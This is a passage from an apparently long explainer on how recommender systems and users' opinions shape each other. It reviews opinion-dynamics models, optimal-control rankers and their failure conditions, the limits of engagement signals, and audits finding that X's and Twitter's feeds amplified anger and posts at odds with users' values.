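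They simulated 100 users over 30 steps, with 200 trials, and found that engagement and polarization both fell as ε rose. They conclude that engineers have to look for a value of ε that balances the two. The trade-off follows largely from their simplified measure of engagement, the product of opinion and content position. If the simulation used that product on a scale from 0 to 1, the measure is also odd for half of the users, because anyone in the lower group who sees the content chosen for them (r = 0) registers no engagement. They acknowledge that random content is a crude remedy, and that a ranker could lose less engagement by picking items that offer another viewpoint but match the user's other interests.

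### Interests that run away

Opinions in these models stay within a fixed scale. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) instead let a user's interest in an item or category grow without limit. They call an interest weakly degenerate if it eventually gets arbitrarily far from its starting point, and strongly degenerate if it also stays away.

The simplest case is an item that the ranker keeps showing, with interest μ changing by a fixed rule:

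μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b

If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth ever more widely. Rossi and colleagues' opinion update has this form when the content stays the same, with k = β − 1. For the neutral user above, k is −0.2, which is why that user's opinion settles.

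Jiang and colleagues prove that when interests change partly at random, weak degeneracy requires very little. Each showing must have some chance of raising the interest when it is above some threshold, and some chance of lowering it when it is below. An interest that moved up and down at random would qualify, so we can conclude little about rankers from this result alone. Strong degeneracy is more worrying and requires more. Once the interest is far from zero, each showing must on average move it further from zero by at least some fixed amount, and no single step may exceed a fixed size.

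They then simulated a user to whom the ranker showed items from a set of 100, five at a time, for 5,000 steps. Clicking an item slightly raised the user's interest in it for about half of the items and slightly lowered it for the rest. Ignoring an item changed the user's interest by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The paper compared five rankers and found that those with better knowledge of the user degenerated faster. The ranker that knew which interests changed most quickly was fastest, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), two standard learning algorithms that balance exploration against clicks, were slower, and random selection was slowest. Every ranker except random selection soon narrowed the feed to about five items.

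Adding a little exploratory noise to the ranker with access to the user's interests sped up degeneration, because the noise helped it find items whose appeal grew with exposure. Only larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration. This complicates the conclusion from the other two models, where more exploration always weakens the ranker's influence on the user.

Jiang and colleagues' main remedy is to keep exploring a growing supply of new items, so that the ranker doesn't have to show any one item indefinitely. UCB and random selection stopped degenerating even when the supply grew fairly slowly, while Thompson sampling needed steady growth. The two rankers with perfect information degenerated at every growth rate tested. Large platforms receive new posts all the time, but this may not help much if a user's interest is in a subject, such as diagnosing oneself with ADHD, because the ranker can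 keep showing new videos about it.

### If only clicks persuade

The weakest part of Rossi and colleagues' model seems to be its assumption that a headline is enough to move a user's opinion. They call this assumption conservative and argue that a user who learned only from opened articles would become more biased, because users mostly open articles they agree with. They are right that those articles would be more one-sided, but the user would also take in fewer of them, so whether the user becomes more biased depends on what happens to their opinion between clicks.

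In a rough calculation for the neutral user, with α = γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the opinion shifts whether or not it drifts back toward its starting point between clicks. If it stays put whenever the user doesn't click, the long-run opinion is about 0.48, slightly higher than the original 0.45, as Rossi and colleagues expected. If it drifts back, the long-run opinion is about 0.37.

In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) asked whether users can limit a platform's influence on their opinions by clicking less. They proved three results for a platform that always recommends the same position. A user who clicks every time ends up between their starting opinion and the platform's position. A user who clicks less and less returns to their starting opinion, but only by giving up the platform's content altogether. A user who cuts back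 only after drifting beyond a chosen limit ends up within that limit.

This is encouraging, but it requires people to notice how far their opinion has moved, which is hard when the new opinion feels like their own. It also depends on headlines having no effect, whereas in the original model, a user who stopped clicking but kept scrolling would be influenced as much as before.

### Content between the extremes

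Rossi and colleagues' ranker makes opinions more extreme, perhaps because it can only choose between articles at −1 and 1. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) allows content to take any position. Its ranker repeats whichever past recommendation got the best response and periodically tries a new one at random.

They solved the case in which the ranker explores only once, at the start, and then keeps showing each user the same randomly chosen position. This ranker never learns anything about the user, but their simulations suggest that the lesson also holds when exploration is rare. If starting opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve and α = γ, the spread of opinions across the population shrinks to 71 percent of its original value, so people become less extreme overall. As α approaches zero, the spread returns to its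 original value, and surveys taken before and after would show no change in the distribution. Yet individuals would have moved by about 1.4 times the original standard deviation, which only a survey that followed the same people could detect.

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, also used a range of positions, 21 in total, but extremes reappeared in their results. They modeled 500 users of an endless video feed and assumed that a video influences users more when they watch more of it. When opinions started out mostly neutral and the ranker did little exploring, the average distance from the mean opinion rose by about 34 percent. An already polarized population became less polarized at every setting they tried.

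Some of the movement toward extremes comes from their rule for viewing time. Under this rule, a user at position 0.3 watches 82 percent of a video at position 1 but only 61 percent of a video at 0.3, the user's own position. If people do prefer content more extreme than their own views, a ranker that follows viewing time will tend to move them toward the extremes. Lanzetti and colleagues assume that people respond best to content closest to their own view, and this assumption does not produce the same effect.

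The more general result, that a ranker can move individuals a long way, holds in both papers. Whether it makes people more extreme depends on what content is available, what they like to watch, how divided they were to begin with, and whether they engage mainly with what they agree with. If people clicked mostly on posts that angered them, which De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge can happen, Rossi and colleagues' ranker would keep showing the neutral user posts from the opposite side, and the user's opinion would hover around zero.

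### Does influence stay constant?

In Rossi and colleagues' model, the thousandth article has the same weight as the first. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) considers people who become less sensitive to recommendations over time. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, declining sensitivity can stop an opinion partway. If the influence of content starts at 0.1 and shrinks by a fifth with each recommendation, the user who started at 0.52 stops at about 0.71, well short of 1. Most of that change comes from the first few recommendations.

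Another possibility is mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) is one of several attempts to build such psychological effects into a simulated loop. It reports similar patterns whether the ranker was given the exact simulated preferences or had to estimate them, so the patterns came mainly from changes in the users rather than from the ranker's errors.

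An experiment with real people suggests that a single constant is not enough. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers read 50 comics from five series and rate each from 1 to 9. A group of 40 rotated through the series, while a group of 38 read ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have been about the same if tastes were fixed.

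The rotation group rated the liberal political comics 0.57 points higher on average, and two other series showed smaller but statistically significant differences. People who didn't read comics daily preferred rotation, by 1.48 points for the liberal comics, while daily readers preferred repetition, by 0.66 points.

The subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The study also measured enjoyment over less than half an hour, not political opinion over months. Still, it is direct evidence that the order of recommendations changes how people respond, and that one γ for everybody would be wrong. This finding is consistent with the existence of a loop, but it means that a precise prediction for a particular user, such as 0.45, can't be relied on.

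### Fitting the models to people

Researchers could settle many of these questions by estimating the weights from data. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes two ways to model how preferences change, either by borrowing a rule from the literature or by learning one from data. It notes that one of the learned models deals mainly with changes caused by outside events, not by the recommendations.

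Studies still often use borrowed rules, even when other parts, such as the data, are real. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) uses a real dataset but draws the ranker's influence on each user at random from between 0.2 and 0.8. In Rossi and colleagues' formula, raising that influence (γ) from 0.2 to 0.8 would move a neutral user's long-run opinion from 0.60 to 0.80, with α fixed at 0.1 and ε at 0.05.

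*The drivers of online polarization* (Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi, 2022) came closer to a test. It used a model in which a feed filters what users see of their friends' opinions. The researchers tried 900 combinations of settings to find the ones that best reproduced the distribution of opinions about vaccines on Facebook, abortion on Twitter, and politics and news on Reddit and Gab. The model captured extreme polarization better than two earlier models.

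But a good match to a snapshot of a population's opinions is weak evidence about how individuals' opinions changed. In Lanzetti and colleagues' example, the same distribution can result from everyone keeping their opinions or from nearly everyone changing theirs. Gab users may also have already held their current opinions when they joined.

It is also difficult to estimate how fast people's opinions change. *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (2024) fits a model to the sizes of real cascades, the chains in which a post spreads from user to user, but acknowledges that it isn't easy to match a simulation step to a period of real time. The model's settings for the number of steps and the size of each opinion change can partly stand in for each other, so a good fit doesn't show the real speed of change.

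None of these studies estimates α and γ for individual users of a real feed. De Pasquale and colleagues list the shortage of validated models, and of data that follow the same users over time, among the field's main obstacles. To estimate γ, researchers would need to vary the mix of content at random and repeatedly ask the same people what they think. Click logs can't replace those questions, because a user who clicks on more articles in favor of car-free streets may have changed their mind or just been shown more of them.

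## Ranking as control of a whole network

Rossi and colleagues model a reader who has no friends. On a social network, a ranker can also change the opinion of someone to whom it shows only neutral content. Suppose users A and B are friends who start out neutral on car-free streets. The ranker shows A only articles in favor (position 1) and B only neutral ones (position 0). In a simple network model, A's opinion settles at 0.48 and B's at 0.19. If they were not friends, A would settle at 0.67 and B at 0. The friendship weakens the ranker's effect on A and passes some of its influence on to B, so inspecting B's feed alone would not explain why B's opinion changed.

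Mariano and Frasca (2026) developed the model behind this example in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. They treat everyone on the network as one controlled process and calculate what a ranker should recommend if it plans ahead indefinitely.

### Four influences on an opinion

Each user i has an opinion xᵢₖ on each topic k. It changes at the rate

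dxᵢₖ/dt = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(xⱼₖ − xᵢₖ) + aᵢ(bᵢₖ − xᵢₖ) + (Σₕ cₖₕxᵢₕ − xᵢₖ) + (uᵢₖ − xᵢₖ)

The first term draws user i toward the opinion of each neighbor j with strength gᵢⱼ. The second pulls the user's opinion back toward their prior belief bᵢₖ with strength aᵢ, an effect called anchoring. The third links topics through the coefficients cₖₕ, so someone who comes to favor cycle lanes may also come to favor car-free streets. The fourth is the ranker's influence, where the recommendation uᵢₖ is the position of the content that the ranker shows user i on topic k.

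Take a user at 0.2 on car-free streets. A friend at 0.8 with a strength of 0.5 contributes 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30. A prior belief of 0 with an anchoring of 0.5 contributes −0.10. If the user is at 0.7 on cycle lanes, and the link gives that opinion a weight of 0.2 and the opinion on streets a weight of 0.8, related topics contribute 0.10. An article at position 1 contributes 0.80. The opinion therefore rises at a rate of 1.1, mostly because of the article. This is partly built in, since the ranker's term has a strength of 1 for every user. (The example of A and B has a friendship strength of 1, an anchoring of 0.5 and a single topic.)

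Mariano and Frasca restrict the links between topics so that opinions settle when there is no ranker. Opinions also settle if the recommendations stay fixed. In this model, then, opinions can fail to settle only if the ranker keeps adjusting its recommendations to them.

### What the ranker minimizes

The ranker chooses its recommendations to minimize a cost that adds up over an endless future. These are the terms for one user and one topic, with a capital letter for each weight:

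| Term | Formula | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | −E·x·u | Rewards content on the user's side |
| Polarization | P·x² | Penalizes opinions far from neutral |
| Deviation | D·(x − x₀)² | Penalizes moving the opinion away from x₀, where it would settle without a ranker |
| Exposure | R·u² | Penalizes strongly one-sided content |
| Neighbor similarity | F·g·(u − u′)² | Penalizes showing a friend different content (u′) |

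Engagement is the user's opinion multiplied by the article's position, much as in Rossi and colleagues' click rule. An article at position 1 gets engagement of 0.8 from a user whose opinion is 0.8 but only 0.2 from a user whose opinion is 0.2, so people with strong opinions contribute more to the engagement the ranker maximizes. The neighbor term imitates collaborative filtering, in which a recommender chooses items for one person based on what similar people liked.

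Two of the penalties measure something narrower than their names suggest. The polarization penalty measures distance from neutral, so a population in which everyone holds an opinion of 0.9 counts as just as polarized as one split evenly between 0.9 and −0.9. The exposure penalty is meant to prevent overexposure, but neutral posts add nothing to it, even if a user scrolls through a thousand of them.

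To see when the weights are compatible, leave aside friends and set x₀ to 0. For a user at x, the recommendation with the lowest cost at that moment is u = E·x/(2R), and the cost is then

(P + D − E²/(4R))·x²

If the bracket is positive, any opinion other than neutral costs the ranker something, whatever it shows. If the bracket is negative, the ranker can profit from the user's opinion, and a stronger opinion brings a bigger profit. The problem is therefore well behaved if

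P + D > E²/(4R)

The polarization and deviation weights together must exceed the squared engagement weight divided by four times the exposure weight. Doubling the engagement weight therefore quadruples the minimum for these two penalty weights combined. If weights differ between users or topics, Mariano and Frasca use the largest engagement weight and the smallest value of each other weight. When the condition holds, exactly one policy is best, and opinions settle under it.

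The condition does not involve friendships, prior beliefs or links between topics, so a platform that accepted the model could check its weights without measuring any of these. It would still need all of them to calculate the best policy.

### One user and a rising engagement weight

The smallest case has one user, one topic, a prior belief of 0 and an anchoring of 0.5. The opinion then follows

dx/dt = −1.5x + u

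Let the cost be x² − w·x·u + u², where w is the engagement weight. The condition becomes 1 > w²/4, so it holds for w below 2. Solving for the best policy gives

u = (1.5 − √(3.25 − 1.5w))·x

| w | Best recommendation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.30x | The opinion halves every 0.4 time units |
| 1 | 0.18x | It halves every 0.5 time units |
| 2 | x | It halves every 1.4 time units |
| 2.1 | 1.18x | It halves every 2.2 time units |
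| 13/6 | None | The cost has a lower limit that no policy reaches |
| 3 | None | The cost can fall without limit |

With no reward for engagement, the ranker shows mild counterarguments. At w = 1, it shows nearly neutral content that leans toward the user's opinion, and at w = 2, it shows content that matches that opinion exactly. In all three cases, the user's opinion moves toward the neutral prior belief.

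At w = 3, the policy u = 1.5x makes dx/dt equal to 0, which freezes the opinion at its current value. The cost per unit of time is then x² − 4.5x² + 2.25x² = −1.25x². This stays negative for any nonzero opinion, so the total cost falls without limit. It falls at a rate of 0.05 for a user at 0.2 and 0.80 for a user at 0.8, which is 16 times as fast.

The ranker can earn even more profit by making the opinion more extreme. Under u = 2x, the user at 0.2 initially brings in slightly less profit, 0.04 instead of 0.05, but every 1.4 time units the opinion doubles and the profit quadruples. There is no best policy, because a more aggressive policy can always overtake any given one later.

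When w is between 2 and 13/6, the condition fails but the user's opinion still fades. At w = 2.1, for example, the ranker can gain briefly from the opinion, and its best policy is to show content somewhat more extreme than that opinion, but the gain shrinks as the opinion fades. Freezing the opinion would give the ranker a loss of (3.25 − 1.5w)·x² per unit of time, which is still a loss at w = 2.1 and becomes a gain only above 13/6, or about 2.17. The condition is therefore sufficient for good behavior but not necessary.

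At exactly 13/6, the total cost keeps falling as the ranker lets the opinion fade more slowly, and it approaches −0.42 times the square of the starting opinion. No policy reaches this limit, because the total cost is zero if the ranker stops the fading altogether.

### Five ways the design can fail

In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (July 2026), Mariano and Frasca classify what can go wrong outside the well-behaved range and construct an example of each failure.

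| Failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The best policy is unstable | One user has opinions on two linked topics. A best policy exists, but under it the opinion on one topic grows forever |
| No policy reaches the optimum | The cost can come as close as one likes to a lower limit without reaching it |
| The cost ignores growing opinions | Engagement exactly pays for the penalties on both topics, so the ranker has no reason to stop the growth |
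| Allowing for prior beliefs leaves the instability in place | Ten users influence one another equally, and their average opinion on one topic runs away |
| The formula for the policy breaks down | No fixed correction to the recommendations can account for the user's prior belief |

In the example with ten users, the most instructive one for a social network, prior beliefs on the first topic range from 0.2 to 1.0. Under the calculated policy, the gaps between users' opinions on that topic settle at fixed sizes, while their average opinion eventually doubles about every 1.4 time units. Their opinions on the second topic settle. Neighbors' influence on one another limits the gaps between them but doesn't stop the whole group's opinion from shifting, and a platform that tracked only disagreement between users would miss this shift.

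The formula's failure is a narrower result. Mariano and Frasca handle prior beliefs by adding a constant to each recommendation, and in their example no constant satisfies the equations. A different form of policy might still work.

All five examples depend on an exact coincidence in the weights, so a platform would be unlikely to encounter them. In the three with runaway opinions, engagement exactly cancels the penalties on at least one topic. A slightly heavier penalty there would make opinions settle, and a slightly lighter one would let the cost fall without limit, as at w = 3 in the one-user case. That unlimited fall is the more serious problem because it happens over a range of weights.

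The July paper also adds a penalty for mismatch, M·(u − x)², which discourages content far from the user's current opinion. The condition becomes

P + D + M > (E + 2M)²/(4(R + M))

In the one-user case, this penalty doesn't change the limit, even though it seems like a natural safeguard against extreme content. For any M, the condition holds only when w is below 2, because near this limit the most rewarding recommendation matches the user's opinion exactly and so incurs no penalty. With other weights, the penalty helps a little. If P + D is 4 and R is 1, a mismatch weight of 1 raises the limit on E from 4 to about 4.3.

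### Policies that need everyone's opinions

In September, Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, turned to designing a ranker within the well-behaved range. They calculate the best set of long-run opinions, the recommendations that would sustain them, and how strongly the ranker should react when opinions differ from that set.

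To choose the best content for one user, the ranker generally needs the current opinions of everyone in the network, because each opinion will eventually affect the others. For a million users and three topics, the ranker would need a table with nine trillion entries to specify how each opinion affects what it shows each user.

The paper therefore limits which opinions the ranker may use for each user. Finding the best policy under such a limit is hard, so Mariano and Frasca solve two easier problems instead. One minimizes an upper bound on the objective function that holds for any starting opinions, and the other minimizes a bound on its average across different starting opinions. They also split the stability check into overlapping groups of users. If every group passes, the whole network is stable, but a stable network may fail the check in some group.

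They tried this on 20 simulated users in four communities, with three topics. The engagement weight was a cautious 0.6; the condition would have allowed up to about 2.9 with the other weights unchanged. For the calculation, they merged two of the communities, leaving groups of 6, 6 and 8. The limited policies ignored only connections between the first and last groups, which have no direct contact. These policies still used more than local information, since they could draw on 304 of the 400 possible pairings of a user with a source of opinions (each user's own included), and on all 20 users for the middle group.

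All the policies reached the same long-run opinions because the limited-information policies took their target from the full calculation. The simulation therefore compares only how opinions moved toward that target. It doesn't measure how much worse the final opinions would be if the ranker also had to choose its target with limited information.

### Doing without a model of the network

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares a ranker that has a perfect model of how opinions spread with one that has no such model. Both receive every user's current opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both must show everyone the same item. Engagement is higher when the item is closer to users' opinions, and neither ranker is penalized for polarization.

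The ranker without a model shows the average opinion. The other uses model predictive control, which means it plans many steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Engagement was better with planning in all 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, but only slightly. Planning helped more when users had fewer connections.

Neither ranker moved opinions much on average. In the sparsest networks, the average user's opinion ended up 0.5 percent away from where it would have been without a ranker. The largest shift for a single user was over 92.5 percent with the planning ranker and 91.6 percent with the other. These percentages are relative to the user's opinion without a ranker, so a move from 0.10 to 0.19 would count as 90 percent.

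One small network gave a very different result. Five moderate users start with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and are easily influenced. A sixth, radical user holds an opinion of 0 and never changes it. The moderates pay no attention to the radical user, but the ranker includes everyone in its average, so its first recommendation is about 0.585, below every moderate's opinion. The radical user therefore influences the moderates through the ranker.

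The planning ranker goes further. It can't change the radical user's opinion, so it moves the other users' opinions toward his until one item suits everyone reasonably well. Its long-run cost was 57 percent lower than the simple ranker's, and it shifted opinions by 24.9 percent more on average. It was not given the goal of radicalizing anyone. The incentive to shift opinions this way is weaker in feeds that personalize for each user, since they don't need a single item that suits everyone.

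Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real platform could achieve these gains, because it would have to know how stubborn each user is. They also prove that under both rankers everyone's opinion ends up between the lowest and highest starting opinions. Opinions can't run away here as they do in Mariano and Frasca's examples, because the engagement measure rewards closeness and gives no bonus for extremity.

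### Learning the network from clicks

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) presents a ranker that also lacks direct access to opinions. In online feedback optimization, a controller repeatedly measures how a system responds and takes a small step that improves its objective. Each round of the paper's version works as follows.

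1. The ranker shows each user content at a fixed position for 60 time steps and counts the clicks.
2. A neural network converts the click rates into estimates of users' opinions.
3. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, estimates how content shown to each user affects every user's opinion.
4. The ranker adjusts each user's content in the direction that should bring more clicks or less polarization.

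The third step makes the ranker "network-aware." If B's opinion changes after A's content changes, that is evidence that A influences B, even if the ranker has no list of their friends. The cost function rewards clicks and, in the simulation, penalizes only opinions beyond 0.5 in either direction.

The researchers simulated 15 users for 25,000 time steps and ran 50 trials. Eight users preferred extreme content on their own side, and seven preferred content close to their own opinion. Compared with a version that treated users as isolated, the network-aware ranker had a polarization cost about 9.3 percent lower and engagement about 1.3 percent higher. Giving more weight to polarization reduced engagement only slightly, which the researchers attribute to the users who liked moderate content. They expect engagement would fall more if every user preferred extreme content.

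Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the ranker as relying only on clicks, which is true once it is running, but its neural networks must first be trained on examples in which users' opinions are known. To collect these, the researchers showed each simulated user a random position for 100 time steps, until opinions had settled, and then recorded a rating of the user's opinion. They did this 500 times, which took 50,000 time steps, twice as long as the main simulation, and produced 7,500 ratings from 15 simulated users. On a real platform, this would mean repeatedly moving people's opinions at random to train a ranker meant to influence them responsibly.

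The ranker provably gets close, on average, to a locally best set of recommendations, with a remaining gap that depends on the errors in its estimates. The proof does not require knowledge of the friendships or the click rule, but it does assume that opinions settle under constant recommendations and that the ranker waits for this before each adjustment. Each adjustment therefore takes months if opinions take months to settle.

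### From the proofs to a real feed

None of these papers fits its model to real users. The proofs show whether a given policy will be stable if opinions change in the assumed way. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge this and present their simplified models as showing that instability can arise even in simple conditions, without implying that real platforms are simple.

The most doubtful assumption in Mariano and Frasca's model is probably that influence is linear. The ranker's term is u − x, so the further an article is from a user's opinion, the more it persuades them. There is no point at which the user finds the article ridiculous and stops reading. The mismatch penalty discourages the ranker from recommending distant content but does not make that content less persuasive. The model also sets no upper limit on opinions or recommendations, so both can grow forever.

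In the one-user case, if the ranker can only show content between −1 and 1, the opinion of a user who starts at 0.2 can never pass 2/3. At w = 3, the most profitable constant recommendation is then one of the two extremes, which holds the user's opinion two-thirds of the way to that extreme. The unlimited growth therefore comes from placing no limit on content, but the incentive to keep a user's opinion away from neutral remains even with a limit.

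The proofs also assume that the ranker plans ahead, which a typical ranker doesn't do. In the one-user case, a ranker with no foresight minimizes the cost at each moment by showing u = (w/2)·x. The opinion then fades if w is below 3, stays constant if w is 3, and grows if w is above 3. With a planning ranker, the opinion stops fading once w reaches 13/6. Foresight makes the ranker more dangerous here because it can accept a small loss now to make the user more profitable later.

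X's published scoring formula has weights for likes and reports but no penalty on users' opinions. A platform with such a formula would set P and D to zero, and the condition then fails for any positive engagement weight. Yet in the one-user case without these penalties, a finite optimum exists up to w = 1.5, because holding an opinion in place against the user's anchoring incurs a large exposure penalty. A failed check therefore doesn't show that a platform's feed is unstable.

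To pass the check meaningfully, a platform would have to add a penalty on opinions, which would require measuring them. Mariano and Frasca assume that the ranker has access to every opinion and to a fixed, known network, but acknowledge that a real platform would have to estimate both from sparse and noisy data. Sprenger and colleagues argue that clicks and comments make such estimates possible. How accurate the estimates can be depends on how closely clicks reflect people's opinions.

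## What engagement tells the ranker and what it hides

A controller can respond only to what its sensors pick up. A feed's main sensor is engagement, but earlier recommenders relied on ratings, such as Netflix's stars. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that it was hard to get people to rate everything they watched or read, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which people produce anyway.

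An app's layout affects how much engagement data the ranker gets. TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe before showing the next, so it gets a viewing time for every video, according to a guide to feed algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a feed of short posts, a user can scroll past forty without leaving a clear reaction to any.

### What a reaction records

A click shows that a headline or thumbnail appealed to someone who had not yet seen the content. Viewing time measures attention, but things that horrify people also hold their attention. A like usually means approval, but *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) notes that some people react to a post just to let someone know they have seen it. People may repost something to endorse it or to mock its author.

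Even a sincere like can be hard to interpret. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a like on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, which could be for the awards, the artist or her dress. The paper came from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, where participants thought that reactions requiring time, effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, were better signs that a user would keep coming back. When YouTube began to reward viewing time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term.

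Reactions also depend on things other than the post, and De Pasquale and colleagues describe four distortions. Position bias arises because people pay more attention to the top of a list. Suppose 90 percent of users look at the first post in a feed and 30 percent look at the twentieth, and one in ten of those who look at the post about car-free streets like it. The post would get likes from 9 percent of users if it were first but only 3 percent if it were twentieth. A ranker that ignored position would treat its own earlier decision to put the post first as evidence that the post belongs there. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the share of users who like the post by the share who look at it, if they know how many look.

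The correction doesn't work for a post that the ranker never shows, because it would mean dividing zero by zero. A missing like may mean that the user disliked the post or that they never saw it, which is called exposure bias. Selection bias arises because users choose what to react to, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement. Conformity bias arises because people imitate each other, so a post with 5,000 likes may get another partly because of the likes it already has.

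Incomplete data can mislead researchers too. Suppose a platform shows posts that score well on either predicted engagement or quality. Posts that score badly on both never appear, so the more engaging posts on display will tend to be lower in quality, even if engagement and quality are unrelated among all posts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that displayed posts are a poor guide to the relationship. Many workshop participants nevertheless believed that engagement and quality often conflict, especially in posts about politics or health. Mark Zuckerberg lent this view some support in 2018, when he wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limits of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

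### Two replies, one signal

Suppose two users reply to the street post, one out of interest and the other out of anger. The numbers below are invented, except the reply weight of 5.0, which X used in August 2026.

| | Interested user | Angry user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply | "Where would the buses go?" | "People like you are ruining this city" |
| What the user wants | More posts like this | Fewer posts like this |
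| What the platform logs | One reply | One reply |
| Predicted chance of a reply to a similar post | Rises from 0.04 to 0.06 | Rises from 0.04 to 0.06 |
| What replies add to that post's score | Rises from 0.20 to 0.30 | Rises from 0.20 to 0.30 |

Similar posts will now rank higher for both users. The scores would differ if the angry user also muted the author or reported the post, since X gives those actions negative weights. But most people rarely use such buttons. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. A platform could have a language model judge the tone of each reply, but would still have to decide what an angry reply means, because some people enjoy arguing.

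### Users' values and what X promotes

There is some evidence that X's ranker has favored posts that clash with its users' values. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and installed a browser extension that collected their ranked For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

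The researchers used a language model trained on human judgments to label the values each post expressed, then estimated how expressing each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the For You feed. The ranker promoted posts expressing a group of values called conservation, which includes tradition, security and obedience to rules (regression coefficient 0.133). It held back posts expressing a group of values that includes caring and the protection of nature (−0.054).

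The researchers compared these results with users' own values using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, at 0.30 on average, with no difference between the parties. The values that the ranker promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own, a weak mismatch overall but a clearer one for Democrats.

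| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values the ranker promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second, preregistered study, the correlation for promoted values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the ranker may have fit Republicans' values slightly. Both groups thought it fit their values better than it did.

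Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Only 6.8 percent of the reactions they recorded were replies, but in the weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the ranker will show them more such posts, which will bring more replies.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis of participants' own reactions used 961 reactions from 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, there were only about 65, split between two parties. If the ranker favors conservation values in general and Democrats care less about those values, that could also explain the partisan gap, without any angry replies. The ranker could have learned to favor them from the whole platform, where likes, reposts and replies fit Republicans' values better. Epstein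 and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs a causal test.

*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Stanford's summary of the study, goes further than the paper by reporting that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But in the study, about 93 percent of reactions were likes and reposts, which tended to go to posts that matched users' values. The summary is more accurate where it quotes the senior author, Michael Bernstein, who says that people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a sign that they want more.

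*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He wrote that X's reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger) in people's feeds, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. The month before his post, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

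Bier gave no data, but his account supports the explanation more directly than the 65 or so replies do, because X could compare feeds before and after the change. The fix relies on a reply to a friend being more likely to be friendly, rather than on detecting anger.

### What users wanted from Twitter

An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), asked users about individual tweets. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each of 806 US users in February 2023, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users read all of them in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

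The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied for the most recent tweets.

| Ranked tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference (SD) |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
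| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Engagement gave the ranker some information about what people wanted, since they liked its choices slightly better overall. For political tweets, however, they would have preferred a plain list of the latest ones. People reported more happiness from the ranked tweets, as the researchers had expected, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, which the researchers had expected to fall.

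They also simulated a feed that used the survey answers as its sensor, selecting the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and fewer tweets came from the other side. When they broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, attacks on the other side became much less common, and the feed did not show users more of their own side.

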